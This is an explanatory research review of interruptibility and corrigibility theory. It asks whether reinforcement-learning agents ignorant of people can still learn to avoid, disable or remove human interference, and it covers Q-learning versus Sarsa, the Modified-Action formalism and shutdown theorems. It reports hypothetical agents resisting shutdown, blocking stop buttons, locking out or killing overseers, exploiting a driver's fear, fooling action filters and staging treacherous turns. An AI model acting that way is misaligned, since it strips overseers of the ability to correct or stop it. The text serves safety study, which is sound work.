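# Whether an AI with no concept of people can learn to neutralize their interference

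## What it means for an AI to have no concept of people

People can usually interfere with an AI system that acts in the world. Interference here means anything a person does that changes what the system does or achieves, such as switching a robot off, pushing it, or taking over its controls. A good deal of AI safety research concerns systems that might learn to resist their overseers, the people who watch a system and can stop or correct it. A few researchers have proposed lowering that risk by keeping the system ignorant of people, in the hope that a system that has never encountered humans will have a hard time working against them.

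However, a system may not need a concept of people to overcome their interference. A robot can learn to get around a locked door or a wet floor without knowing that a person locked the door or spilled the water. To the robot, a person with a hand on the off-switch might be another such obstacle.

### A stop with no visible cause

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either stay indoors and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, so it gets no reward for the trip.

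The same job can be simulated with the person out of the agent's view. The agent's inputs give its own position and the positions of boxes, shelves and doors. A supervisor watches a screen and, on half of the trips outside, presses a key that freezes the agent until the trip is lost. The agent can detect only that its moves have stopped working, because its inputs don't include the supervisor or the key.

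How the agent interprets this depends on how it learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world, receives a reward (a number), and ends up in a new state. Its observations may show only part of the state. In this warehouse, the supervisor is part of the state but does not appear in the observations. An episode is one run of steps from start to end, such as one shift. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and value is the total future reward it expects from a situation or an action. Later rewards usually count for less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

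Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of every action a in every state s, and corrects the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the old estimate.

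If each trip is a whole episode, the γ term drops out. With α set to 0.1 and a starting estimate of 1 for "go outside", one frozen trip lowers the estimate to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.81. A completed trip then raises it to 0.829. Over many trips the estimate drifts down and hovers around 0.5, while the estimate for sorting sits at 0.6, so the agent ends up staying indoors. The rule has no term for the cause of the missing reward. The supervisor has permanently changed the agent's behaviour in a direction she did not want, and the agent has learned to escape her with no information about her except the zero rewards.

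Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to interventions being part of the task from the agent's perspective. They also prove that some learners, including Q-learning, escape the bias under certain conditions. One is that engineers must build the stop as an override that replaces the agent's chosen action with another, rather than as an event in its environment. In the simulated warehouse the stop is an event in the environment, so the proof does not apply.

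### Four things that "no concept" can mean

The warehouse agent has no concept of people in one plain sense, but the phrase can mean at least four things, and a system can fit one meaning without fitting another.

- The system's observations contain no people. This is the supervisor behind the screen.
- The system's training data contain no people. A program that learns only from generated puzzles meets this condition, and a language model trained on human writing fails it about as badly as possible.
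- Nothing inside the system represents people, whatever went into it. For a neural network this means that no pattern of internal activity keeps track of a person, of where she is or of what she is about to do.
- The system represents people, but only as moving objects. It can predict that a tall, warm, slow-moving thing will cross the aisle, and it has no notion that the thing sees, wants or plans anything.

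Designers can decide whether people appear in an AI's observations and training data by choosing its sensors and dataset. These choices don't settle whether the trained system represents people internally, so someone has to test for that. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to detect what information is there. Any hope that ignorance makes a system safe depends on the system having no internal concept of people (or on the weaker condition that it represents them only as objects without minds), while the measures available to designers mostly act on inputs and data.

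Researchers are working on removing knowledge from AI systems after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers methods that reduce text models' knowledge of biohazards, and reports that they make models safer but less useful for some good purposes. Knowledge of people is presumably much harder to remove than knowledge of pathogens, because nearly everything people write contains traces of them.

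### Four ways to neutralize interference

Neutralizing interference means making it ineffective. The warehouse agent could do that by compensating for the interference, avoiding it, or disabling or removing its source, and these methods require very different amounts of foresight.

Compensating means cancelling the effect of interference after it appears. Suppose the supervisor drags the agent three cells off its route instead of freezing it. An agent whose policy is to head for the yard door from wherever it stands will walk the three cells again. It needs no foresight, only some measure of how far it is from where it should be. A thermostat compensates in the same way when somebody opens a window. A frozen agent cannot compensate until the freeze ends, and one that is permanently shut down cannot compensate at all.

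Avoiding interference means keeping away from the situations where it tends to happen, as the agent does when it gives up on the yard. This requires a record of which states and actions went badly, but no representation of the stop itself. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes learners that may link interruptions to particular states and "deliberately avoid them", and adds that in a group each learner may pick this up from the interruptions of the others. "Deliberately" suggests more than the mechanism requires, since a table of value estimates is enough.

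Disabling means breaking the mechanism through which interference works, such as a button, a radio link, or a door the operator has to come through. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how a robot that learns on the job, occasionally trying random actions, could come to do this by luck. If one of those actions happens to block the way to the stop button, the operator cannot get there, the trial runs longer and earns more reward, and the robot may then prefer to block the button. Riedl and Harrison write that the agent "does not need to be aware of the big red button" to discover that locking a door or disabling the operator makes trials longer. They also think that hiding the button from the sensors does not help, because the agent may infer it from its other observations.

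So an agent can learn to disable the button by accident, without foresight, but only if it has lost reward to interruptions, has hit on the disabling action at least once, and has trained long enough for the credit to reach that action. In Riedl and Harrison's small simulation, agents that nobody interrupted during training left the switch alone. By contrast, an agent with the foresight to work out that the button stops it could disable the button on its first attempt.

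Removing means getting rid of the source of the interference. In the warehouse, that means locking the supervisor out of the building, or worse. If she does not expect it, this requires no more than disabling does. A learner that finds its trials run longer when a certain large object is on the far side of a door may learn to shut the door. If she does expect it, she can come back with a key, cut the power, or change the procedure so that the trick stops working. To stay ahead of her, the agent would have to predict what she will notice and how she will respond.

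The need for foresight depends more on whether the overseer adapts than on the choice among these ways. An agent can learn to overcome fixed interference through repeated trials. It has much less to learn from if the overseer changes her methods or needs to succeed only once. For example, an agent that she switches off permanently after its first offence gets no second trial. Simulated training does allow more trials, because the software starts a new episode after every shutdown and the agent can learn from its accumulated losses.

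### The ignorance argument

The hope in the opening paragraph can now take the form of an argument, the ignorance argument, with three premises.

1. To neutralize interference, a system must anticipate it.
2. To anticipate interference, a system must represent its source, which is people who watch, judge and step in.
3. A system that its designers have kept from people cannot represent them.

If all three premises hold, a system kept from information about people cannot neutralize their interference. The argument is valid, but there are four ways a system might get around its premises.

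An agent that learns by trial and error can neutralize interference without anticipating it. The warehouse agent never expects anybody to freeze it, but it stays inside because it estimates that going outside leads to low reward.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines on target, also gives a reason to doubt this premise. A disturbance is an outside input that the controller did not choose, and disturbance rejection means cancelling the effects of such inputs to keep the system on target. An autopilot can hold its heading in a crosswind without a theory of the weather. If a person's push is just another disturbance, the controller does not need to predict it in order to cancel it.

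Planning with a model of the physical world casts doubt on the premise that an agent must represent the source of interference to anticipate it. A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the present state and an action, and a planner chooses actions by comparing the futures its world model predicts. Suppose the warehouse agent's world model has learned that a short beep precedes every freeze and that beeps reach the agent only when a certain door is open. The planner will then tend to favour futures in which the door is shut. The agent anticipates the freeze, but the source it represents, loosely speaking, is a beep rather than a person.

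Implicit models undermine the remaining premise, that a system kept from information about people cannot represent them. An implicit model is information about something that a network encodes without anyone training it to. If the freezes come only between nine and five, with a gap around noon, a good enough predictor of freezes will end up tracking something that follows an office worker's schedule. That is some information about people, though not yet a concept of a person.

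Through trial and error, disturbance rejection or physical planning, a system could neutralize people's interference while remaining ignorant of people in all four senses. A system that learns an implicit model of people is no longer ignorant of them. These routes don't refute the weaker claim that a system without a model of people will be *worse* at neutralizing interference, especially from overseers who adapt. Most of what researchers have claimed is closer to this weaker version.

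### What the proponents claimed

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the strictest proposal on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* page. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues limited goals set by a user. The builders of a behaviorist genie prevent it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It would still be capable of some very large achievements because it would be extremely good with material objects and technology. Yudkowsky's listed aims for the design include keeping the AI from manipulating its programmers, reasoning about distant superintelligences, and running simulations of minds so detailed that mistreating them would be a crime. The list does not include making the AI accept shutdown. Corrigibility is the property of letting overseers correct or shut down a system without resistance, and Yudkowsky writes that a behaviorist genie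 "would still require most of genie theory and corrigibility to be solved".

His requirements also make the restriction broad. The builders would need a reliable way to tell every time the AI was trying to model a human, and he counts modeling anything that humans partly affect. That includes the freezes in the warehouse, so an agent that merely learned to predict them would already violate the restriction. A sceptical commenter beneath the page objects for a different reason. The commenter finds it hard to imagine researchers who can more or less control an AI until it starts thinking about people, and suspects that such a bug would point to something deeply wrong that would cause trouble one way or another.

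Yudkowsky kept ignorance and shutdown apart in later work too. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he mentions that he is writing a list of principles, for a piece of fiction, for an AI that carries out a single task without destroying the world. The list, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, has separate entries for "Behaviorism" and "Shutdownability". Shutdownability requires more than a single button, since the AI must also build off-switches into its machines and plans. Behaviorism is included for a largely unrelated reason, which is that an AI that models a hostile mind in detail gives that mind a way to influence it.

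Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued that researchers should put more effort into safe designs that don't use models of humans. Much of their case is about checking a system's work. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people who inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about what people approve of, the fact that its design looks good is weaker evidence that the design is good, much as a high exam score is weaker evidence of understanding when the student has studied only past papers.

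Kumar and Garrabrant come closest to the ignorance argument when they discuss bugs. They worry that a faulty system might find ways into secure systems, hide its intentions and activity, or manipulate people, and they write that these tasks are "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans". Such a model would help a system infer what mistakes its overseers might make and which loopholes they might miss. The comparison leaves open whether an ignorant system could still do some of these things with more difficulty, and whether it would accept shutdown. Their list of existing research that needs no human models includes safely interruptible agents, measures of side effects, and containment. If ignorance alone made a system accept interruption, there would be little reason to list interruptibility.

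They also acknowledge obstacles, one of which they call "implicit human models". A transit system is for humans, so it is hard to specify the task of designing one without modeling them. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. They suggest training an AI in a procedurally generated virtual environment, which seems to them significantly less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video.

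Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the question in a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. They disagreed about how well people could oversee a system that models humans and how useful a system without human models would be.

By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had shifted from what the system could do to what its overseers could verify. He guessed that with perhaps twenty years of work, people might learn to look inside a system and distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models humans to manipulate them from one that models them for legitimate reasons. A ban on all human models would at least be a rule that somebody could check. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and wanted people to give feedback on a system's reasoning as well as its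 results. He conceded during the conversation that feedback on reasoning puts more information about humans into the system than he had realized. Garrabrant acknowledged a drawback to his own approach. A system that does not learn how to reason from humans has to learn it through something like evolution, and people may find the result alien and hard to understand.

Garrabrant thought three claims were plausible enough to deserve attention: an AI without human models could do powerful scientific work, it would be safer, and its work would be enough to get the world through the dangerous period. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, as proof that the approach can work for some problems, but he expected that learning general reasoning from humans would nearly always be easier.

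Shah also gave the clearest argument for why an AI's ignorance of people might protect them. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, then turns on its overseers. Shah said a system that does not know about humans will not do this successfully, because it would need to model them. He mostly accepted this argument for systems somewhat smarter than humans. But he said a very capable system with goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including humans, and it could learn fast. Garrabrant did not dispute this, and replied that he would not want people to rely forever on systems that don't know about humans.

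A listener then suggested, and neither of them could rule out, that an AI that knows nothing about humans but reasons well about agents in general might attack whoever is running it, simply because that person is an agent. Garrabrant said such reasoning was already scary, though less so than reasoning about humans, and that he did not know whether a system could do very powerful work without it.

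## Theorems on learners whose actions are overridden

The ignorance argument holds that an agent's ability to neutralize interference depends on its knowledge of the people behind it. Researchers have proved what an agent will learn to do under one kind of interference, in which its actions are overridden while it is still learning. The result depends on the agent's learning rule and on how its engineers record the overrides, and knowledge of people does not appear in the mathematics.

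### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

The warehouse agent learned to stay indoors because the supervisor's freezes appeared in its data as a property of the yard. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by treating an interruption as a change within the agent. A different policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions, and the environment responds to them as it would to any others.

Their interruption scheme has three parts. An initiation function I maps the agent's history so far to a number between 0 and 1, which is high when, for example, an operator has sent a stop signal or the robot has come close to a cliff. An interruption policy, written π^INT, picks the actions during the interruption, such as backing away from the edge. A number θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the interruption takes effect. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it carries out action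 a after history h is

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta\,I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta\,I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

With θ at 0 the agent always follows its own policy. With θ and I both at 1, the interruption policy has full control.

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning leave no lasting mark on what it would do without them. More exactly, for every initiation function and every interruption policy there must be a schedule along which θ rises to 1 and

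$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\big]=0$$

Here h_{<t} is the history of the interrupted agent up to time t. V^π is the value of following the agent's own policy from that point without further interruptions, and V* is the value of the best possible policy under the same conditions. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between the two values shrink to zero. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep choosing the yard no matter how often someone had stopped it there.

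Such an agent does not collect the most reward it could. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1 the agent can earn 1 by moving to state 2, or 0.9 by staying put. In state 2 it can earn another 1, unless an interruption makes it take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions it can earn 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions take effect in state 2 at least half the time, the same behaviour yields less than 1.75, while staying in state 1 forever yields 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives will therefore stay out of state 2, the only state where the overseer can interrupt it.

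### One overridden step under two learning rules

Q-learning and a closely related method called Sarsa differ in a single term, and that term decides whether they are safely interruptible. Like Q-learning, Sarsa keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a) and moves them towards a target step by step. It takes its name from the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The two targets are

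$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Suppose the agent takes a step with a reward of −1 and no discounting (γ = 1). In the state it reaches, its preferred action has a value of 10, but the overseer overrides that choice and the agent carries out an action with a value of 2. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the agent took it, so its target is −1 + 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent carried out, so its target is −1 + 2 = 1.

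If the estimate for the first step is 9 and the learning rate is 0.1, Q-learning leaves the estimate at 9, while Sarsa lowers it to 9 + 0.1 × (1 − 9) = 8.2. If the overseer steps in on half the visits, Sarsa's estimate will hover around 5, midway between its two targets, 1 and 9. If there is also a detour worth 7 that never passes the overseer, Sarsa will learn to take it, while Q-learning will keep going past her.

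Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, meaning that it estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including the overrides. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent does something else. When an override makes a Q-learner take the action worth 2, the agent updates its estimate for that action, but its estimate of 10 does not change.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa in general is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change. At an interrupted step, their Safe Sarsa computes its target with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. In the example, the draw would nearly always give the action worth 10, and the target would be 9 again.

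### What the guarantee requires

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the learning rate shrinks, but slowly enough that later experience still affects what the agent learns. Permanent shutdown breaks the first assumption because the agent can't reach any other state afterwards. Other kinds of theorems cover that case, such as the impossibility result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025).

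The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and interruptions can prevent this. If a stop fired every time the robot came near the loading dock, the robot would never find out what its other actions do there, so θ has to start below 1. It then rises, making interruptions increasingly reliable as learning continues and the agent's random exploration fades.

The exploration rate has to fall slowly, and θ has to rise slowly. In one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and θ is set to 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is then at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent still takes each action infinitely often. If θ rose much faster, the corresponding sum could be finite, and the agent might stop learning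 about some actions.

With c′ equal to 1, a stop signal takes effect with probability 0.9 on the hundredth visit to a state and 0.99 on the ten-thousandth. Orseau and Armstrong explain in Remark 2 that θ is the probability that the agent obeys once a person presses the button, not how often she presses it. An overseer who wants the full guarantee must therefore accept a button that sometimes fails, and fails most often early in training, when the agent is least skilled. They leave open whether θ can rise faster.

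They also extend the result to an ideal agent that no computer could run. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. With θ set to 1 − 1/log(t+1), this agent meets the weaker version of safe interruptibility. If human beings are computable, the list includes worlds that model people in full detail, so the agent could in principle learn everything about its overseer and remain indifferent to her overrides. Its indifference therefore doesn't depend on ignorance of people.

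### The Modified-Action formalism

Orseau and Armstrong study interruptions in which a signal arrives and another policy takes over for a while. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalizes this to any process that can change an agent's chosen action before it is carried out.

They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P_S(s′ | s, a), a reward function R and a discount factor γ. To these they add one function, and call the result a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process:

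$$\widetilde{\mathcal M}=(S,A,P_S,P_A,R,\gamma),\qquad P_A(a\mid\pi,s)=\Pr(\text{action } a \text{ occurs in state } s \text{ when the policy is } \pi)$$

The ordinary model is the special case P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s), where the agent's choice always goes through. Langlois and Everitt call π the *virtual* policy and the distribution of actions actually taken the *empirical* policy. P_A depends on the whole policy as well as the action chosen at that moment, so it can represent a supervisor who reads a neural network's internal activity and lets the agent proceed only if she is satisfied.

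The definition does not mention people. Langlois and Everitt list several causes of modified actions, including hardware defects in a robot's motors, exploration noise, physical damage, and errors from compressing a policy to fit a small chip. If a worn motor and a human supervisor made the same substitutions in the same situations, they would be the same function P_A, and a learner would treat them identically. The theorems do not include a concept of people, so having one could not help or hinder the learner.

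Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner might work against P_A. It has an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers policies that steer the world towards states where modifications constrain it less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off-switch. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it shapes the policy itself to escape modification in whatever state it is in. The agent might choose actions that don't trigger the constraint, or training might favour a network that looks interpretable to the overseer but isn't. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

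Whether a learner has these incentives depends on its objective. Langlois and Everitt analyse four objectives that all lead to the optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process but can lead to different policies when P_A changes actions.

*Reward maximization* means finding the policy with the highest total reward while treating everything between policy and reward as a black box. Evolution strategies do this by mutating a population of policies and keeping the ones that score well. Proposition 1 states that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal with the modifications in force. A reward-maximizing learner can have both incentives.

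*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

P_A does not appear in this equation. By Proposition 2, the equation's solution is the optimal policy for the same environment without modification, and the learner has neither incentive. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to arbitrary modifications, including ones that depend on the whole policy.

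The *virtual policy value* objective replaces the maximum with the value of a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. Safe Sarsa uses this objective, which by Proposition 3 leads to the same indifferent policy. The *empirical policy value* objective, used by ordinary Sarsa, draws the next action from P_A instead. By Proposition 4, this objective yields the true values of any given policy with overrides in force. The agent then picks the highest-valued action as if it were sure to be carried out, so it accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. It can have the state incentive but not the policy incentive. The objective's equations have no solution in some environments, such as one Langlois and Everitt construct where the modification applies only if the policy chooses a particular action with certainty.

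| Objective | Typical learner | Steers to states with less override | Shapes the policy to escape override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Possible | Possible |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Safe Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Ordinary Sarsa | Possible | No |

Langlois and Everitt also prove that the table-based versions of Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa converge to these solutions where a solution exists, provided that every action occurs in every state infinitely often. No general exploration rule ensures this, because a modification can permanently rule out an action. Their small experiments matched the analysis. Their proofs also correct an earlier explanation by Jan Leike and colleagues, who attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to on-policy versus off-policy learning. That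 explanation fails because Safe Sarsa is on-policy but still ignores overrides.

An agent that is indifferent to modifications cannot learn from them. Suppose the overseer always blocks the action worth 10, forces the one worth 2, and would allow a third worth 6. A reward maximizer will learn to choose the 6, which may be just what the overseer wants, but a Q-learner will go on proposing the 10 forever. Langlois and Everitt point out that it will also fail to notice when it is damaging itself. Orseau and Armstrong raise a related difficulty with an agent that somebody stops every night at two o'clock for an hour. Its designers would want it to plan ahead and finish or put down what it is doing, and Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

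### Overrides and world events

These proofs of indifference hold only if the training record shows the action that occurred. If it instead shows the action the agent chose, the override counts as part of the environment's response to that action, and the same Q-learner has reason to avoid being overridden.

In the earlier example, with the overseer overriding on half the visits, the agent's best route depends on which action is recorded, even though the overseer's behavior and the learning rule stay the same. If the record shows the executed action, the preferred action keeps its value of 10 and the step leading to it keeps its value of 9. If the record shows the chosen action, the preferred action appears to yield 10 in about half the cases and 2 in the rest. Its estimated value settles around 6, the step before it is worth −1 + 6 = 5, and the detour worth 7 becomes the better route.

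Langlois and Everitt note that an experimenter can deliberately choose which action to record. If she wants an agent to ignore a supervisor's stop but avoid a hazard that makes its own movements unreliable, she can record the executed action for the stop and the chosen action for the hazard. The code that writes the record then distinguishes a person's correction from an ordinary mishap, and someone has to specify that distinction in advance for each kind of interference. Recording the chosen action also works only when the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state. If a supervisor bases the modification on the rest of the policy, it cannot be represented as a state transition.

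Many kinds of interference leave no executed action to record. If a person holds a robot's wheels while the software sends the command "forward", the log would normally record "forward, no movement", though a careful engineer could detect the stall and record "stand still" instead. If a person shoves the robot sideways, none of its available actions may match what happened. There is also no executed action to record when the warehouse supervisor freezes the agent by halting its simulated body. The learner treats all of these as places where moving forward doesn't work, as it would a wet floor.

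Orseau and Armstrong accordingly limit their claim to an agent that people can interrupt only in the ways its designers have specified. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) goes further, stating that the approach requires a state space that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. This is natural in a gridworld, where the agent's choices come from outside the grid, but a physical robot is part of the world it acts on, and cutting its power changes that world.

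Engineers who build automatic safeguards face the same choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Some designers treat the filter as part of the environment and leave the learner to discover its effect. Others build it into the policy, so that training accounts for the filter's response. The paper proves that the optimal value functions of the two designs are the same under mild assumptions. Both kinds of learner adapt to the filter, so neither design gives the indifference that Orseau and Armstrong sought.

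They also describe a side effect, which they call action aliasing. If a filter caps a vehicle's speed at 30, proposals of 40 and 90 both come out as 30 and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer 40 to 90. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which gives the learner an explicit reason to avoid correction. With a speed cap this is harmless, because the learner can escape the penalty only by proposing a legal speed. The same penalty on a human overseer's corrections would also reward the learner for going where she cannot see it or reach the controls.

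### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, an override of one is an event in the environment of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes the controls to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never does. Braking slows both cars and reduces the reward each receives. When Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake because he is afraid of a collision, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. It neutralizes Adam's interventions by exploiting his fear, but it only needs to learn that following closely brings more reward.

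The paper replaces Orseau and Armstrong's definition with one suited to groups. The new definition requires that exploration continue and that each update to an agent's estimates have the same probabilities whether or not interruptions are possible. Q-learning can meet this condition if agents observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own, as a small game shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Agent B currently prefers 1, and interruptions force it to play 1. When agent A plays 0, it earns 1 only if B explores, randomly picks 0, and is not interrupted. This happens with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is B's exploration rate and θ is the probability that B is interrupted. With ε at 0.2, the probability is 0.1 if B is never interrupted and 0.01 if θ is 0.9, so A's estimate for action 0 depends on how often B is interrupted.

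The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and to discard those steps. But discarding data can mislead a learner. If interruptions happened only on arrival in a certain state, a learner that dropped those steps would learn that the state was unreachable. The proof avoids this problem because, in the paper's model, interruptions depend on the current state and actions, not on their outcome.

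### Neural networks and policy gradients

These proofs concern learners that store a separate value for every state and action. Most current systems use neural networks, and many adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is discouraging for black-box versions, which optimize total reward with overrides included.

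In the more common design, the actor-critic, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates value. Engineers must again decide what to record after an override. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the options in a benchmark. Recording the executed action helped when the safeguard moved an action to the nearest safe one, and hurt when it substituted a different action outright. This is probably because the substitute is often one the policy would rarely have chosen, which misleads a learner that treats the data as its own behaviour. The indifference proofs require recording the executed action, but the paper recommends this only with off-policy methods and so advises many learners against it. A later textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends that the critic learn from the executed action when a safety module blocks or changes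 the proposed one.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended the Modified-Action formalism to agents that see only part of their surroundings and rely on memory. They trained a simulated drone to steer through traffic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method. During an override, the actor keeps proposing actions, but the training procedure sets its credit and blame for those steps to zero. The critic still learns from everything that happened, including the overrides.

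In theory, this arrangement falls short of indifference. In the worked example, a critic trained on real outcomes would value the state where the overseer waits at about 6 instead of 10. Zeroing the credit at the overridden step does not change the credit at the step before it, so the actor would still learn to take the detour. Conrad and colleagues gave their drone little chance to learn such a detour, because they timed the training overrides at random rather than tying them to particular places. Their aim was also different, since they wanted the drone to fly well once it regained control.

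They found that this was a separate problem. Even when an override leaves an agent's values unchanged, it changes the path the agent has flown and so the contents of its memory. Overrides left less task information readable in the network's memory and raised the risk of a collision after the drone regained control. They tested three designs that signal to the network when its last action was not its own. The best one cut collisions after an override by 74 per cent and mission failures caused by overrides by 69 per cent, compared with an ordinary network trained on the same kinds of interruption.

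Other recent work aims for learners that adapt to overrides. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a shield, a monitor that replaces an action if the risk of eventually breaking a safety rule would be too high even if a cautious backup policy took over afterward. The goal is to find the highest-reward policy that keeps this risk below a set bound, so a learner that succeeds has taken the constraint into account. The strictest guarantees are for table-based learners. The neural-network version depends on a well-calibrated learned model of the environment.

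Conrad and colleagues' drone got its information about overrides from two numbers, the action it proposed and a flag for whether something replaced that action. The simulated supervisors included an onboard safety system, a cautious remote pilot, a hostile intruder steering towards other aircraft, and a lost radio link that left the drone flying straight ahead, and the flag was the same for all of them. The network learned to cope with overrides without any input that identified a person as the cause.

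## Theorems on optimal agents and states of shutdown

The learners in the last section discovered interruptions by experiencing them. An agent that already knows how its world works could foresee a shutdown and avoid it the first time. According to an informal argument from 2008, such an agent would have a reason to do so under almost any objective. Several theorems have since made parts of that argument precise.

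### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built to play chess without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that a robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. The same reasoning applies to any goal that the robot has to be running to achieve. This is an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful.

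*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) takes the argument further by having the robot compare possible futures. It wins no games in the future where someone unplugs it, so it acquires the subgoal of preventing that. If it also believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, and its chess goal gives it no reason not to. Guarding the cable only requires knowing that a pulled cable ends the chess, but going after the roboticist also requires expecting him to come back, at least in the way the robot might expect a moving object to keep returning to the same spot.

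Nate Soares and colleagues argued along the same lines in *Corrigibility* (2015), which also set out four conditions for a better-behaved agent. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) lists them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*: the agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. Ignorance of people would help an agent meet some of these conditions and make others harder to meet. An agent that doesn't know it has programmers is unlikely to try to deceive them, but it also won't repair a shutdown button for their sake.

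### Four places to end up

A small example shows how far the chess argument extends to other goals. Suppose a warehouse robot will end its day in one of four states and stay there: at the sorting bench, in the yard, at the charging dock, or switched off. It knows how to reach each state and cares only about the reward for its final one. We don't know its reward function, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, say the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

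Ties have probability zero, and the four draws are interchangeable, so each state, including "off", has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the chance that "off" is best would be one in a hundred.

This result depends on foresight. Suppose the robot must first choose between "off" and a corridor that leads to the other three states. If it cares about where it ends up, it still picks the corridor three times out of four. If its discount factor is 0, it considers only the next state's reward and picks each option half the time.

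The calculation does not depend on what causes the shutdown. The odds are the same whether a person flips a switch, the battery runs out or the agent falls down a lift shaft.

### The general theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version that doesn't need independent draws. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and assume the agent follows an optimal policy, one that earns the most reward possible.

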